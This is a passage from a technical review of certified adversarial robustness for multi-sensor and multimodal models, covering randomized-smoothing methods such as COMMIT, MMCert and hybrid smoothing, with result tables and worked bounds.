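If M₁/σ₁ is 0.3 and M₂/σ₂ is 0.4, the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.5 and q is about 0.31. If the 31st percentile of confidence is above 0.8 at every tested angle, the median is above 0.8 at every angle in the range. A similar calculation gives a bound on how far the box can move.

Huang and colleagues applied this to a car in front of the vehicle in the CARLA driving simulator. The car either turned by up to 30 degrees in each direction or stood between 10 and 15 metres away. They used 62 scenes for each kind of change. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, but they rely on the assumption that, within a small enough step, the data never change more than they do between the two ends of the step. The researchers checked this assumption only by experiment.

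The tests covered two single-sensor detectors, MonoCon for cameras and SECOND for LiDAR, and two fusion models, CLOCs and FocalsConv. CLOCs combines candidate boxes from a camera detector and a LiDAR detector. It is close to late fusion, although its combining step is learned. FocalsConv merges image features into a LiDAR network, which is mid fusion. Each cell in the table below gives two certified rates: the percentage of scenes in which confidence stays above 0.8, and the percentage in which the overlap between the predicted and true boxes stays above 0.5.

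| Model | Turned up to 10° | Turned up to 30° | 10–15 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. CLOCs was the only model with a certified rate above zero for accurate boxes over the widest ranges. But for turns of up to 20 degrees, its certified rate for boxes was 69.4%, compared with 100% for SECOND. For turns of up to 30 degrees, the camera-only model did better than CLOCs on confidence.

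A certified rate of zero means that accuracy couldn't be proved, not that an attack succeeds. When the car was between 10 and 11 metres away, FocalsConv's certified rate for accurate boxes was 0%. But Huang and colleagues searched that range in steps of a millimetre, and the smoothed model's boxes were accurate in every scene. The proof was too loose to guarantee this. The results also don't show which fusion point is more robust, because CLOCs and FocalsConv differ in much more than where they fuse.

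### When an attacker replaces a few elements

Some attackers change only a few parts of an input but can change them completely, for example by replacing whole video frames. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models against such attacks by deleting data instead of adding noise. The system runs the model many times, each time on a small random sample from each modality, and takes a vote over the results.

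If a sample contains none of the changed elements, the attack can't affect that run. Suppose modality i has nᵢ elements, the attacker changes rᵢ of them and the system keeps kᵢ. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that a sample avoids every change is

s = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] · [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

The attack can affect at most a share 1 − s of the votes. In the worst case it takes them all from the winner and gives them to the runner-up. Apart from a small rounding correction, the answer is therefore safe if

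p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − s)

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested this on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. The system keeps 5 of each clip's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight image frames and eight audio frames, s is about 0.61, so the winner needs a lead of 0.78. At this level of attack, the model had a certified accuracy of more than 40%. The comparison method, randomized ablation, samples from a single pool of image and audio frames, and its certified accuracy was 0%.

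That comparison probably exaggerates MMCert's advantage, because each clip had only 100 runs. By the same formula, the pooled method needs a lead of about 0.92. But if the permitted error of 0.1% covers all eight emotions, even 100 unanimous runs prove only that the winner's share is at least 0.914. The pooled method therefore had almost no chance of certifying any clip, however stable the model was. When the attacker changed ten frames of each kind, MMCert needed a lead of 0.93, so it reached the same limit and its certified accuracy was also zero. More runs might have raised both results.

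The second test was marking the drivable road in KITTI images from colour and depth. MMCert again did better than the pooled method at every attack size. It can keep a different fraction of each modality, and Wang, Fu and colleagues recommend keeping less of the modality the attacker can change more. Both models in the study use mid fusion, but the certificate would apply to any design.

### Mixing two kinds of input

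Gaussian noise suits pixel values and distances, but not inputs such as words or on-off switches, where a small change has no meaning. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a joint certificate for a model with both kinds of input.

Certifying the two inputs separately isn't enough when one model processes them together, because two changes that are each harmless alone can together change the model's answer. This can happen when a joint attack targets a mid-fusion model.

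The hybrid method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens (words or word fragments) in the text. For each possible noisy image-text pair, it calculates the ratio of the pair's probability after the attack to its probability before. In the worst case, the model is right only on the pairs with the lowest ratios. The method calculates how many correct votes would remain in that case. Because the image noise is continuous, exactly one cut-off ratio separates the pairs this model gets right from those it gets wrong.

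Delattre and colleagues tested the method on text and images, not sensors. They used LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe content, and pairs in which the text and image were each safe alone but unsafe together. For attacks that append tokens to the text, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 for image-only smoothing. The average certified number of appended tokens was 3.07, compared with 3.26 for text-only smoothing. Joint protection reduced the average more when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, from 1.02 tokens to 0.33.

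These radii aren't comparable with the 0.32 in the crossing example, because Delattre and colleagues counted an input as flagged if the share of "unsafe" votes stayed above 0.0046%, about one in 22,000, rather than requiring a majority. With a noise level of 1 and half the votes "unsafe", their rule certifies a radius of 3.9, while a majority rule certifies nothing.

The simpler two-sensor formula is enough for a camera and a LiDAR because both produce continuous data. The hybrid method would be useful for a system that combined a camera with, say, a door switch.

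### Certifying each sensor's model separately

With late fusion, separate certificates can be combined because changing one sensor's data doesn't affect another sensor's network. Suppose a camera network and a depth network each give the correct answer a smoothed probability of 0.9, with noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, and the system averages the two probabilities. The camera's probability stays above 0.5 for any camera change below 0.32, and the depth sensor's does for any depth change below 0.64. If both stay above 0.5, so does their average. An attacker therefore can't change the answer even by altering both inputs at once, as long as each change is below its own limit. In the black-box certificate, the two changes had to share a single limit.

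As in the earlier example of three averaged detectors, adding an equally confident radar network would protect the answer against camera changes of any size, as long as the attack doesn't reach the other two sensors. But each network must be accurate on noisy data from its own sensor alone, which is difficult because a jointly trained model may reach 0.9 even when none of its sensors could do so separately.

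*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure but combines the networks' outputs with weighted logical rules instead of averaging them. One such rule is that any image of a gorilla is also an image of a great ape. If an attack changes the "gorilla" network's answer but not the "great ape" network's, the rules lower the system's confidence in the false answer. The method first uses smoothing to find the range in which each network's probability must stay under attack, then bounds the final answer over every combination of probabilities within those ranges. Computing the exact bound is generally intractable for rules of this kind, so the method uses a looser one.

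In the main test, 25 networks recognised primate species and groups at a noise level of 0.25. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Size of change | Networks attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0 | 53.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3 | 52.4 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 76.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34.2 | 20.0 |

The rules helped most when few networks were attacked. All 25 networks classify the same photograph, although Yang, Zhao and colleagues call them sensors. A real change to that photograph would reach all of them, so an attack on only 10% isn't realistic here. It would be more realistic for a system with physically separate sensors, which the researchers didn't test.

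### Patches, false objects and running time

The budgets in most of these certificates are too small to cover the attacks that have defeated driving models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, three times the camera allowance in the crossing example. MMCert allows complete changes to individual pixels, but only to a few. With its settings for the road images, it covers at most 35 changed colour pixels out of 465,750, even when the vote is unanimous, so a 6-by-6-pixel patch would exceed the limit. The main exception to these small budgets is late fusion with at least two clean, accurate sensors.

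COMMIT's guarantee covers only real cars in front of the vehicle, so it doesn't prevent a detector from reporting a car that isn't there. MMCert's theorem also covers added elements, so it could in principle be used against false LiDAR points. On RAVDESS, its certified accuracy was above 40% with ten frames of each kind added, although it was zero with ten changed. But to cover 20 added points, about as many as Hallyburton and colleagues needed, the system could keep no more than 3.4% of the LiDAR data. The real car in their example had 238 points, so the detector would have to find it from about eight.

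Repeated runs also make certificates slow. With 1,000 noisy runs for each tenth of a degree, COMMIT needs 600,000 runs to certify one scene against turns of up to 30 degrees. Huang and colleagues point out that this work usually happens before deployment, but a certificate for a test scene doesn't extend to a new street. The hybrid method of Delattre and colleagues takes about 500 seconds per input on a high-end processor, or 44 seconds in a faster version with weaker guarantees. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying single images nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, by approximating how noise passes through the network. A similar speedup would cut the hybrid method's 500 seconds to about 50, which is still far too slow for a car that processes several frames a second.
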